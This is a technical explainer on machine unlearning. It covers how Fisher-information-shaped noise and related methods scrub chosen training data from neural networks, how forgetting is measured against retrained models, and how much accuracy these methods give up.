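# Fisher information and added noise as ways to make a trained network forget data, and what they cost in accuracy

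## What it means for a network to forget, and how forgetting is measured

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model already trained on them. The model here is a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that is higher when the predicted probabilities fit the true labels less well. Deleting a photograph from the disk after training doesn't change the weights, so the photograph's influence on the model remains.

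*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces the field to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data erased. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits Cao and Yang (2015) with the goal that researchers still use, which is to make the updated model statistically the same as one trained from scratch without the deleted data.

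One family of methods does this by changing the weights directly, which is called scrubbing. These methods use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on each weight, random noise to hide what the weights still contain about the data to be forgotten, or both. Noise also damages what the network should keep, so the practical question is how much accuracy the network loses for a given amount of forgetting.

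### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the examples to be removed, and the retained data are the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both, while the retrained model is trained from scratch on the retained data alone. The retrained model is the standard for measuring forgetting because nothing in it can have come from the forget set.

Retraining is also the obvious solution, but an operator who receives deletion requests every week would have to repeat the entire training run every week. The operator would also have to keep the full dataset, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names as the main drawback of retraining. Another exact method takes less computation. It splits the data into portions and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model, but Sarmasarkar, Koloskova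 and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that this sacrifices some of the model's usefulness. Approximate methods start from the original weights and aim to get close to the retrained model with much less computation.

Even a perfect match to a model retrained without the forget set removes only that set's influence and does not guarantee privacy for the people whose data remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* shows that for some tasks, under any definition of forgetting that perfect retraining satisfies, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct essentially all the training data.

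A network that has forgotten a photograph should usually still classify it correctly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) measured this with a small image classifier in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. From Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities, they chose 100 photographs of one person as the forget set. The original model made no errors on those photographs. A model retrained without them got 15.3% wrong, and it recognised the rest because it had learned enough from other pictures of the same person. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the same experiment gave an error of 19.3%. A method that drives the error on such a forget set to 100% therefore overshoots by 80 points or more. The retrained model gets every image in the forget set wrong only when that set is a whole class, because it then has no examples of that label to learn from.

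*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as only the additional knowledge the network has because it trained on the forget set. For a single example, the paper uses a memorisation score, which is the probability that the network predicts the example's given label when the example is in the training data, minus the same probability when it is not. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores close to 1, because no network would produce that label without having trained on the picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to 0, and forgetting it should change almost nothing. The 15.3% on Lacuna-10 is in effect an average score of 0.153 for the group. The paper calls this goal "untraining" and separates it from removing an entire concept or behaviour when the forget set holds only a few samples of it. A network retrained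 without those few samples is the wrong standard for that second goal.

Forcing a network to make errors on the forget set can also expose which data it was meant to forget. One crude method assigns random labels to the forget set and continues training. Golatkar and colleagues measured the entropy of the resulting outputs, or how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the labels. On the forget set, the entropies clustered at the value for pure guessing, a pattern that no network trained without those images would show. Anyone who ran a batch of photographs through the network could use this pattern to pick out the forgotten ones. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

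### Comparing distributions

Training depends on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so different seeds give different weights from the same data. The 19.3% on CIFAR-10, for example, is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. There is therefore no single retrained network for a scrubbed one to match. The proper comparison is between two distributions over seeds: networks trained on all the data and then scrubbed, and networks trained only on the retained data.

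The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

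Suppose that, over many seeds, original models classify one photograph from a forget set correctly 99% of the time and retrained models 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20), or about 0.18 nats. If scrubbing brings the 99% down to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.04 nats.

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is the average KL divergence between the second quantity's distribution given the first and its overall distribution. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the photograph went into the training data. Learning the result for certain gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An attacker who sees only whether the network classifies the photograph correctly gains 0.058 nats if the networks trained on it are unscrubbed, and 0.010 nats if they are scrubbed as just described. Golatkar and colleagues prove that this mutual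 information is at most the average divergence from networks trained without the forget set. In the example that limit is 0.09 nats, the average of 0.18 when the toss put the photograph in and zero when it kept the photograph out.

Under the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a piece of data can add information about where the data came from. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, applies this rule to a chain that runs from the forget set to the trained weights, then to the scrubbed weights, then to the outputs. Information about the forget set cannot increase at any step, so a limit on what the scrubbed weights contain also covers every readout function, meaning any test that anyone might apply to the weights or the outputs. A limit on what the outputs reveal does not cover the weights, because an operator can delete a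 label from the output layer while the weights keep all the information they had.

Researchers can compare the distributions directly when the model is very small. Golatkar and colleagues did this for a logistic regression, a classifier with only a few weights, by training it 100 times with different seeds. Nobody can map a distribution over millions of weights this way, so for larger networks researchers try particular readout functions or prove an upper limit, such as the information bound for Gaussian noise.

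The divergence is easy to make small if accuracy does not matter, because adding noise with very high variance to every weight removes everything the network learned, including what it learned from the forget set.

### The Fisher information matrix

Noise of the same size can ruin a network or leave it almost untouched, depending on which weights receive it. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity. Write p(y|x, w) for the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for input x, and g for the gradient of ln p(y|x, w), the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight. The entry of the matrix for weights i and j is

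F_ij = average of g_i · g_j

where the average runs over the inputs x and, for each input, over labels y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. If every weight i moves by a small amount d_i, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ Σ F_ij d_i d_j. A direction in which this sum is small is one where the weights can move without much effect on the predictions.

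The Fisher information matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries. Most work keeps only the diagonal, one number F_ii per weight. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) calls this standard practice in the neighbouring fields of pruning (removing unneeded weights) and continual learning (training on a series of tasks). *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes the diagonal entry as how much the output changes when that one weight changes slightly. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, and the full matrix gives exactly zero for that move, whereas the diagonal counts both changes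 as harmful.

The Fisher matrix also approximates the curvature of the loss. The exact curvature is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a deep network and can have negative directions, where the loss bends downward. The Fisher matrix has no such directions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, for the usual classification loss, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that shrinks as the network fits its training labels better and vanishes when the fit is perfect. Curvature matters for forgetting because it allows a Newton step, a jump to the estimated minimum of the loss on the retained data, and because it predicts how much a given amount of noise will raise that loss.

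Many programs compute the Fisher matrix using the true labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions. Researchers call the result the "empirical Fisher", although Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not an empirical estimate of the Fisher matrix. Suppose a model with a single weight gives probability 0.99 to the correct one of two labels, for an input x = 1. The gradient is 0.01 for the correct label and −0.99 for the other. Weighting the squared gradients by the model's own probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, which equals the curvature of the loss. Using only the true label gives 0.01² = 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of 99. Large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so their empirical Fisher is close to zero where the true curvature generally is not.

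How much the method of computing the Fisher diagonal matters in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. Van de Ven compared five methods in elastic weight consolidation, a continual-learning technique that uses Fisher values to protect weights important for earlier tasks. On an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, all five reached about 99% accuracy, although one shortcut needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. On a harder benchmark made from CIFAR-10, the exact diagonal gave 84.9%, labels sampled from the network's predictions 83.8% and true labels 83.3%, against 69.5% with no protection. Tuning the penalty strength apparently recovers most of the accuracy lost by using true labels. There is little reason to accept the remaining loss, since sampling one label from the network's predictions takes no more computation than looking up the true one.

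### (ε,δ)-unlearning and the Gaussian mechanism

KL divergence is an average, and an average can hide a rare outcome that gives the forget set away. The stricter standard bounds every outcome. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call a procedure (ε,δ)-unlearning if there is a reference procedure with no access to the forget set such that, for every forget set and every set R of possible weights,

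Pr(scrubbed weights in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(reference weights in R) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that the reference produces 10% of the time must come out of the scrubbing procedure between 9.05% and 11.05% of the time. With ε = 5 the permitted factor is 148, and the guarantee means very little. The δ is a small allowance of probability outside the rule. Retraining achieves (0,0).

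The reference may be plain retraining, or it may be the scrubbing procedure itself, noise included, applied to a model that never trained on the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use the second version. The definition does not require accuracy, so two networks whose accuracy has been equally ruined satisfy it.

The definition comes from differential privacy, which requires that a computation's output distribution stay nearly the same when any one person's record changes. Differential privacy protects everyone in advance, whereas unlearning concerns only a given forget set, after training. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, point out that a differentially private model meets their single-example version of the definition without scrubbing, but that a model can meet it without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier,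 which stores its training examples, is not private, yet deleting a stored example removes it perfectly. Private training usually lowers accuracy considerably, which is why removal on request seemed likely to preserve more of it.

Guo and colleagues explain that scrubbed weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted data. In their example, a linear model has one weight per training example, and each weight is exactly zero unless its example was present. If a removal method leaves a weight at 0.001, anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the example was there.

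Noise hides such residues. The Gaussian mechanism, in the form that Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, restate, adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of a result. Its standard deviation is

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the largest possible distance between the two results that must become indistinguishable. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times Δ.

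Much of the accuracy lost in certified forgetting is due to this formula. The noise depends on the largest distance that could occur, even if the actual distance is tiny, and nobody has shown that Δ is small for a deep network. The simplest remedy is to shrink the weight vector until its length is at most C, so that two such vectors differ by at most 2C. With the same ε and δ, each weight then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 19C, while the entire weight vector has length at most C. Koloskova and colleagues use this method as a baseline and remark that it often performs poorly in practice.

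The classical formula holds for ε below 1 and gives more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang derive the exact minimum, which cut the noise variance by at least a third in their experiments. Any larger improvement has to come from a smaller Δ or from a way of adding noise that does less harm. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn that reporting a single pair (ε,δ) gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture of the protection.

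### The usual tests

Most scrubbing methods for deep networks have no such proof, so researchers test the scrubbed network and compare it with a retrained one. The test that takes the least compute measures the error rate on the forget set, the retained data and fresh test data. Golatkar and colleagues report the following errors on Lacuna-10 for four simple methods.

| Method | 100 photographs: forget set | 100 photographs: test set | Whole person: forget set | Whole person: test set |
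|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Retrained model | 15.3% | 10.3% | 100% | 18.4% |
| Further training on retained data | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 0.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 18.4% |
| Random labels for the forget set | 6.0% | 12.0% | 90.2% | 18.8% |
| Deleting the label from the output layer | 100% | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |

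Of these tests, only error rates measure the loss of accuracy, and they also expose obvious failures. For example, after further training on the retained data, the network still made no errors on the data it was supposed to forget. But matching a retrained model's error rates is weak evidence of forgetting. Raising the loss on all of one person's photographs reproduced those rates exactly, and deleting a label comes close without changing the rest of the network.

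Relearn time tests for information that remains in the weights even if the outputs don't reveal it. The tester trains the scrubbed network further and counts the epochs, or passes through the data, until its loss on the forget set falls below a threshold. If the network recovers much faster than a retrained one learns the same examples, the weights still held information about them. The simple methods in the table had removed very little by this test. A slow recovery is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because damaged weights also learn slowly. The count also depends on the set-up. The 2019 experiments retrained on the forgotten data, whereas Golatkar and colleagues in 2020 fine-tuned on the complete dataset, so the two papers' counts are not comparable.

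A membership inference attack tests whether an example was in the training data. The 2020 paper trains a small classifier to distinguish retained data from test data by the entropy of the network's outputs, then applies it to the forget set. The target is the share of the forget set that the attack labels as training data when run on the retrained model. A higher share means the scrubbing was incomplete, while a lower share may mean that the forget set stands out as unnaturally unfamiliar, which is the Streisand effect again.

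Researchers can also compare the outputs of the scrubbed and retrained networks directly, by adding up the differences between their probabilities over all labels and averaging over examples. This catches changes in confidence that error rates miss. But it requires retraining a network, which scrubbing is meant to avoid, and a single retrained network is only one draw from the distribution of networks that retraining could produce. Golatkar and colleagues also note that an attacker who designs the query carefully may extract a lot of information even when the outputs nearly agree.

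These tests can refute a claim of forgetting but cannot establish one, because a better readout function may always exist. Membership inference can also quantify a failure to forget by giving a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attack flags 60% of scrubbed networks as having trained on the forget set, and wrongly flags 10% of reference networks. With δ = 0, the definition then requires e^ε to be at least 6, so ε is at least about 1.8 and any smaller claimed value is false. Sarmasarkar and colleagues build a formal audit on this principle. They repeat training and scrubbing with different parts of the data in the forget set, use an attack to infer which parts were there, and convert its success rate into a lower bound on ε at a chosen confidence level. A high bound is direct evidence of poor forgetting, but a low one may only mean that the attack was weak.

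## Fisher forgetting: noise shaped by the curvature of the loss

Fisher forgetting adds Gaussian noise to every weight of a trained network, with the most noise on the weights that matter least to the retained data. Golatkar and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, in the published version of the paper that introduced the Lacuna-10 tests. They derived it for a loss shaped like a simple bowl. The derivation calls for shifting the weights as well as adding noise, but on deep networks they added only the noise.

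### Loss and information in one formula

Golatkar and colleagues combine the loss on the retained data and the remaining information about the forget set in one quantity to minimise, the Forgetting Lagrangian:

ℒ = E[ L_r(S(w)) ] + λ · KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retained data) )

Here w is the vector of trained weights, S(w) is its scrubbed version, L_r is the loss on the retained data and E is an average over the randomness in training and scrubbing. S₀ is a reference procedure that has no access to the forget set. The number λ is the largest rise in loss that is acceptable for removing one more nat of information.

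The KL term is out of reach for a network with millions of weights, so Golatkar and colleagues compare training runs that share a seed, and prove that

KL( scrubbed ‖ reference ) ≤ average over seeds of KL( scrubbed with that seed ‖ reference with that seed )

Once the seed is fixed, training on all the data gives a single weight vector w, and training on the retained data gives a single vector w′. Suppose that the scrubbing procedure moves w to h(w) and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and that the reference adds the same kind of noise to w′. The results are two Gaussian clouds of the same shape with different centres, and the divergence between them is

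½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′)

For a single weight, this is half the squared distance divided by the noise variance. With a distance of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.5 nats. Doubling the standard deviation reduces it to 0.125 nats.

The local bound can be far too high. For example, there might be only two equally likely seeds, where training gives w = 0 and w′ = 1 with the first, and w = 1 and w′ = 0 with the second. Over both seeds, w and w′ have the same distribution, so the true divergence is zero, but with a noise variance of 0.01 the local bound is 50 nats.

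### The exact shift for a quadratic loss

Under the Gaussian formula, an operator can reduce the information in two ways, by moving h(w) closer to w′ or by adding noise in the directions where they differ. For a quadratic loss, the operator can move h(w) exactly to w′.

Let the loss on all the data have curvature matrix A and its minimum at w_A, and let the loss on the retained data have curvature matrix B and its minimum at w_B. Training starts at w₀ and follows the gradient downhill continuously for a time t. The two runs then end at

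w = w_A + e^(−At) (w₀ − w_A)

w′ = w_B + e^(−Bt) (w₀ − w_B)

An operator who has w can solve the first equation for the starting point w₀ and put it into the second. Write d = w − w_A and d_r = w − w_B for the displacements of w from the two minima. Both come from gradients at w, since d = A⁻¹∇L(w), with L the loss on all the data, and d_r = B⁻¹∇L_r(w). The substitution gives

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt) e^(At) d + e^(−Bt) (d_r − d) − d_r

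and h(w) equals w′ exactly, for every seed and every training time. At t = 0 the shift is d + d_r − d − d_r = 0, as it must be, because neither network has trained yet. The main text of the paper prints the middle term as (d − d_r), which would give a shift of 2(d − d_r) before any training. The proof in its appendix has the correct sign.

As t grows, the starting point stops mattering and the two terms with exponentials vanish. What remains is a Newton step on the retained loss:

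h(w) = w − B⁻¹ ∇L_r(w)

In an example with a single weight w, the retained loss is 2(w − 1)² and the forget-set loss is ½(w − 6)². Training on all the data minimizes their sum and ends at w = 2. The retained loss has gradient 4 and curvature 4 there, so the step subtracts 4/4 and gives w = 1, the same value as retraining.

The operator doesn't need the retained data to compute this step. At the minimum of the total loss the two gradients cancel, so the retained gradient is minus the forget-set gradient, which is −4 in the example. If the operator saved the total curvature of 5 after training, subtracting the forget set's curvature of 1 gives the retained curvature of 4 needed for the step.

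Golatkar and colleagues tested the time-dependent formula, with noise added, on the logistic regression they had trained 100 times with different seeds. The forget set was one of two clusters of points that made up a class. They stopped training after ten epochs, before it had converged, so the plain Newton step would not have been enough. Scrubbing made the two distributions of weights overlap almost perfectly, with less than 1 nat of information left. Even here, they had to cap one of the matrix exponentials, which can grow very large when real training departs from the idealised path.

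### The best shape for the noise

Real losses are not quadratic and training moves in discrete steps, so h(w) will differ from w′ by some error. Golatkar and colleagues treat this error as random, with mean zero and covariance Σ_h, and ask which noise covariance Σ minimises the Lagrangian.

Near h(w), the noise raises the retained loss by ½ tr(BΣ) on average, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The slope of the loss contributes nothing because the noise is as likely to go up as down. Averaging the Gaussian formula over the error gives ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h) for the information. The quantity to minimise is therefore

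½ tr(BΣ) + ½ λ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h)

Setting its derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives B = λ Σ⁻¹Σ_hΣ⁻¹, which rearranges to

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h

If the error has the same variance σ_h² in every direction, the solution is Σ = √λ · σ_h · B^(−1/2). A direction with 100 times the curvature of another gets a tenth of the noise variance.

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, the error variance is 0.01 and λ = 1. The formula gives the first weight a noise variance of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 and the second 0.1/√1 = 0.1. The loss rises by ½(100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.55, and the information left is ½(0.01/0.01 + 0.01/0.1) = 0.55 nats. Equal noise on both weights that raises the loss by the same amount has a variance of about 0.0109 and leaves more information, about 0.92 nats. If each weight is off by exactly 0.1 and an attacker knows both possible centres, the best test correctly tells the scrubbed network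 from the reference 70% of the time with Fisher-shaped noise and 75% of the time with equal noise.

Raising λ to 4 doubles the loss increase to 1.1 and halves the information to 0.275 nats. The product of the two stays at 0.3025 whatever λ is, because in general

loss increase × information = ¼ σ_h² (√b₁ + √b₂ + …)²

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the curvatures. Within this approximation an operator can never get below that product by adjusting λ, and halving the information always doubles the damage.

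When every weight gets equal noise, the product is ¼ σ_h² times the number of weights times the sum of the curvatures, or 0.505 in the example. The advantage of shaped noise therefore depends on how unequal the curvatures are, and disappears if they are all the same. If 1% of the weights have curvature 100 and the rest have 0.01, shaped noise leaves about 25 times less information for the same loss.

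The shift is valuable because the error variance σ_h² multiplies the whole product. If the shift cuts the remaining error to a third, the variance falls to a ninth, and the operator can reach the same information at a ninth of the loss.

### Deep networks: the noise without the shift

For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced the curvature matrix with the diagonal Fisher on the retained data. They found the diagonal too crude for the Newton step but good enough for the noise. They dropped the shift, set h(w) = w, and arrived at

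S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n

where F is the diagonal Fisher and n is standard Gaussian noise. The exponent is −1/4 because a variance proportional to F^(−1/2) means a standard deviation proportional to F^(−1/4).

The diagonal of B can fail when used to compute a step, but it works for predicting the average effect of independent noise. Consider a loss that depends only on a sum of weights, ½(w₁ + w₂)², with both weights at 1. Each weight has gradient 2 and diagonal curvature 1, so the diagonal step subtracts 2 from each. Both end at −1, and the loss is unchanged. With ten such weights, the diagonal step multiplies the loss by 81, because each weight's update is large enough to correct the whole error by itself. Independent noise changes the loss on average by ½ Σ B_ii Σ_ii, which involves only the diagonal of B, so the diagonal predicts this change exactly.

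Later work confirms that a better approximation of the curvature makes the shift usable. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies such a step to language models using K-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices and keeps many of the interactions between weights. The step follows the gradient that increases the loss on the forget set, rescaled by the inverse curvature on the retained data. This is the form of the Newton step that doesn't need the gradient on the retained data.

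They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with 10% of the authors as the forget set. After one step, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from a retrained model's (p = 0.85). The model's utility score was 0.57, against 0.61 for the retrained model. In a comparison on a smaller model, diagonal curvature reached high forgetting scores only with a large loss of utility. The method adds no noise and has no formal guarantee. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, 200 steps of further training restored nearly all the suppressed biology knowledge.

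Golatkar and colleagues also departed from their own formula for the noise. They report in their appendix that F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4) as the scale of the noise, which makes the variance proportional to 1/F. In theory this should be a poor choice. In the two-weight example, noise of this kind that raises the expected loss by the same 0.55 has variances of 0.0055 and 0.55 and leaves 0.92 nats, no better than equal noise. But that calculation assumes the error is the same size in every direction. If the error variance is itself proportional to 1/B, then ΣBΣ = λΣ_h also gives noise proportional to 1/B. The better results with F^(−1/2) therefore suggest that the original and retrained weights differ most where the curvature is low, which is plausible because the loss hardly constrains the weights there.

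Golatkar and colleagues' second method, variational forgetting, finds the noise by optimisation. The Fisher matrix depends on gradients at a single point, which can mislead when the loss surface is rough. Variational forgetting instead minimises

E[ L_r(w + n) ] − λ ln|Σ|

over the noise covariance Σ, where n is now noise drawn with that covariance and |Σ| is its determinant, which grows with the volume of the noise cloud. This searches for as much noise as possible in all directions for a given rise in the retained loss, with the loss measured at the noisy weights. For a quadratic loss the answer is Σ = 2λB⁻¹, again a variance proportional to one over the curvature. The loss then rises by λ for every weight, so with the value of λ that they used, 5 × 10⁻⁷, a network with a million weights would lose 0.5.

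### Why the method needs pretraining

Without the shift, w must lie close to w′ before any noise is added. That requires stable training, in which leaving out a few examples still leads to similar final weights.

Training from random weights is not stable in this sense. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights and the same sequence of data, but slightly altered one network in each pair at some point. In a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) learning CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier between the two final networks, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between them. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of the training. Removing a forget set usually alters the data within the first few steps, when training is most sensitive.

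Golatkar and colleagues avoid the sensitive phase by pretraining. Both the original and the retrained model start from a network trained on other data, so their weights change less during training and have less opportunity to diverge. They plotted the loss on the retained data along the line between the two finished models and found it convex and almost flat. Noise along this line would therefore hide the difference between the models while barely raising that loss, but finding the line requires the retrained model.

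Kwok and colleagues found that networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on CIFAR-10 are much more stable than networks trained from random weights. Golatkar and colleagues used the same pair of datasets. The stability finding does not hold for language models, where longer pretraining sometimes made later fine-tuning less stable.

Pretraining also limits which requests an operator can honour, because the bound covers only information that entered after pretraining. The forget set must therefore not overlap with the pretraining data. A year after the CVPR paper, the same group's *Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2021) still described removing information from the weights of a standard convolutional network as an open problem, with initial results only at small scale.

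### The experiments

In the main experiments, Golatkar and colleagues pretrained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 or on Lacuna-100, which has photographs of 100 celebrities who do not appear in Lacuna-10. They then trained it on CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10 and scrubbed either a whole class or 100 images from one class. The table gives averages over three seeds. The original model makes no errors on its training data, and the retrained model makes none on the retained data.

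| | Lacuna-10: 100 photographs | Lacuna-10: whole person | CIFAR-10: 100 images | CIFAR-10: whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, original | 10.2% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Test error, retrained | 10.3% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| Test error, Fisher | 14.5% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Test error, variational | 13.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 22.8% |
| Forget-set error, retrained | 15.3% | 100% | 19.3% | 100% |
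| Forget-set error, Fisher | 8.0% | 100% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Forget-set error, variational | 8.0% | 100% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Retained-data error, Fisher | 4.8% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Retained-data error, variational | 4.8% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| Information bound, Fisher (thousand nats) | 3.3 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 458.1 |
| Information bound, variational (thousand nats) | 3.0 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 371.5 |

Retraining without 100 CIFAR-10 images raises the test error only from 14.4% to 14.6%. Fisher forgetting raises it to 19.8% and makes the network misclassify 8% of the training images it was supposed to keep. When a whole class is forgotten, the Fisher-scrubbed network's test error is 2.6 points higher than the retrained network's on both datasets. The variational version does slightly better in some columns and worse in others, but the differences are mostly within the variation between seeds.

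Both methods did better than the simple baselines on relearn time. The noisy networks took longer to relearn the forget set, closer to the time a retrained network needs, although some of that delay may just be due to damage to the networks. The entropies of their outputs on the forget set also moved closer to those of a retrained network.

The method removes a whole class much more selectively than it removes 100 images. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate why with two networks trained from the same seed, one on all the MNIST handwritten digits and the other on the same digits without the 5s. Some of the filters, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, respond specifically to 5s and differ between the two networks, while others are identical in both. Filters that respond only to 5s have little Fisher information on the remaining digits, so the method destroys them with heavy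 noise.

The network has no filters specific to a hundred images out of a class. For the 100 Lacuna photographs, the Fisher-scrubbed network had an error of 8.0% on the forget set and 4.8% on the retained data, a gap of 3.2 points, compared with 15.3 points after retraining. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, variational noise led to a higher error on the retained data (8.8%) than on the forget set (6.3%). When the Lacuna experiment was repeated with a reduced ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the same method gave errors of 11.7% on the retained data and 3.0% on the forget set.

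This is unsurprising given the formula, because without the shift, the forget set affects the result only by being absent from the data used to compute F. Leaving 100 images out of a large dataset hardly changes F, so the network receives nearly the same noise whichever 100 images the operator wants to remove.

Low-curvature directions seem a sensible place to add noise meant to erase memorised examples. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly different weight directions respond to memorised and ordinary text. In one layer of a 7-billion-weight language model, the lowest-curvature half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, while the highest-curvature tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Deleting the low-curvature directions suppressed verbatim recitation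 but also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, attribute the pattern to averaging. The Fisher matrix is a mean over examples, so directions that many examples use add up, while the contribution of a direction that serves one memorised example is divided by the size of the dataset. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, which a ResNet-20 could learn only by memorising. When they kept only the top 45 or so Fisher directions in the first layer, the network stayed close to its best accuracy on ordinary images but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated the ordinary images from the noise images.

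Bernstein and colleagues stress that this procedure cannot make a network forget chosen examples, because it acts on memorised content in general. Fisher noise has a similar limitation. If the network memorised retained images in the same flat directions as the forget set, noise there will erase both. This is consistent with the rise in error on retained images from zero to between 2.6% and 8%.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested Fisher forgetting without pretraining. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 200 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes, then scrubbed half of one class. The scrubbed network reached 88.8% accuracy on test images, against 94.8% for a retrained one, and 92.7% on the retained data, against nearly 100%. It relearned the forget set in 3.0 epochs on average, about as fast as the retrained network, which took 3.3. Its average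 gap from the retrained network over four measures (accuracy on the retained data, accuracy on test images, error on the forget set, and the failure rate of a membership inference attack) was 9.5 points, larger than the unscrubbed original's 7.8. The method collapses in other ResNet-18 experiments, described below with selective synaptic dampening.

### What a bound of thousands of nats means

To calculate the information bound for a deep network, Golatkar and colleagues apply the same noise procedure to the original and the retrained weights and take the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. This requires the retrained weights, and an operator who had those could use them instead of adding noise to the original ones. The theorem also requires an average over many seeds, but they calculated each bound from one seed.

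The upper bounds for Fisher forgetting range from 3,300 nats for 100 photographs to 458,100 nats for a CIFAR-10 class. A correct yes-or-no answer to whether the whole forget set was in the training data carries at most 0.69 nats, so a bound of 3,300 nats does not rule out a membership test that is always right. Separate answers for each of the 100 photographs would carry at most 69 nats in total.

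If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, 3,300 nats would mean that the original and retrained weights were √(2 × 3,300), or about 81, noise standard deviations apart. An attacker who had both weight vectors could tell almost without error which one the operator had scrubbed.

These totals grow quickly because every weight contributes. Suppose each weight in a million-weight network differs from its retrained value by only a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. Each weight then adds 0.005 nats, for a total of 5,000 nats. The bound also grows with the size of the forget set when λ is fixed.

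The network may leak less than a high bound suggests. The bound covers an attacker who knows the entire training procedure and has unlimited computing power. Comparing runs with the same seed can also inflate it, as in the example where the bound was 50 nats but the true divergence was zero. In their next paper, Golatkar and colleagues bounded what an attacker who sees only the network's outputs can learn from each query.

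Even the large bounds rule out the most extreme leaks. The 33,400 nats for 100 CIFAR-10 images equal about 6 kilobytes, or 60 bytes per image, while one uncompressed image takes up 3,072 bytes. Nobody could reconstruct all 100 images exactly from 6 kilobytes.

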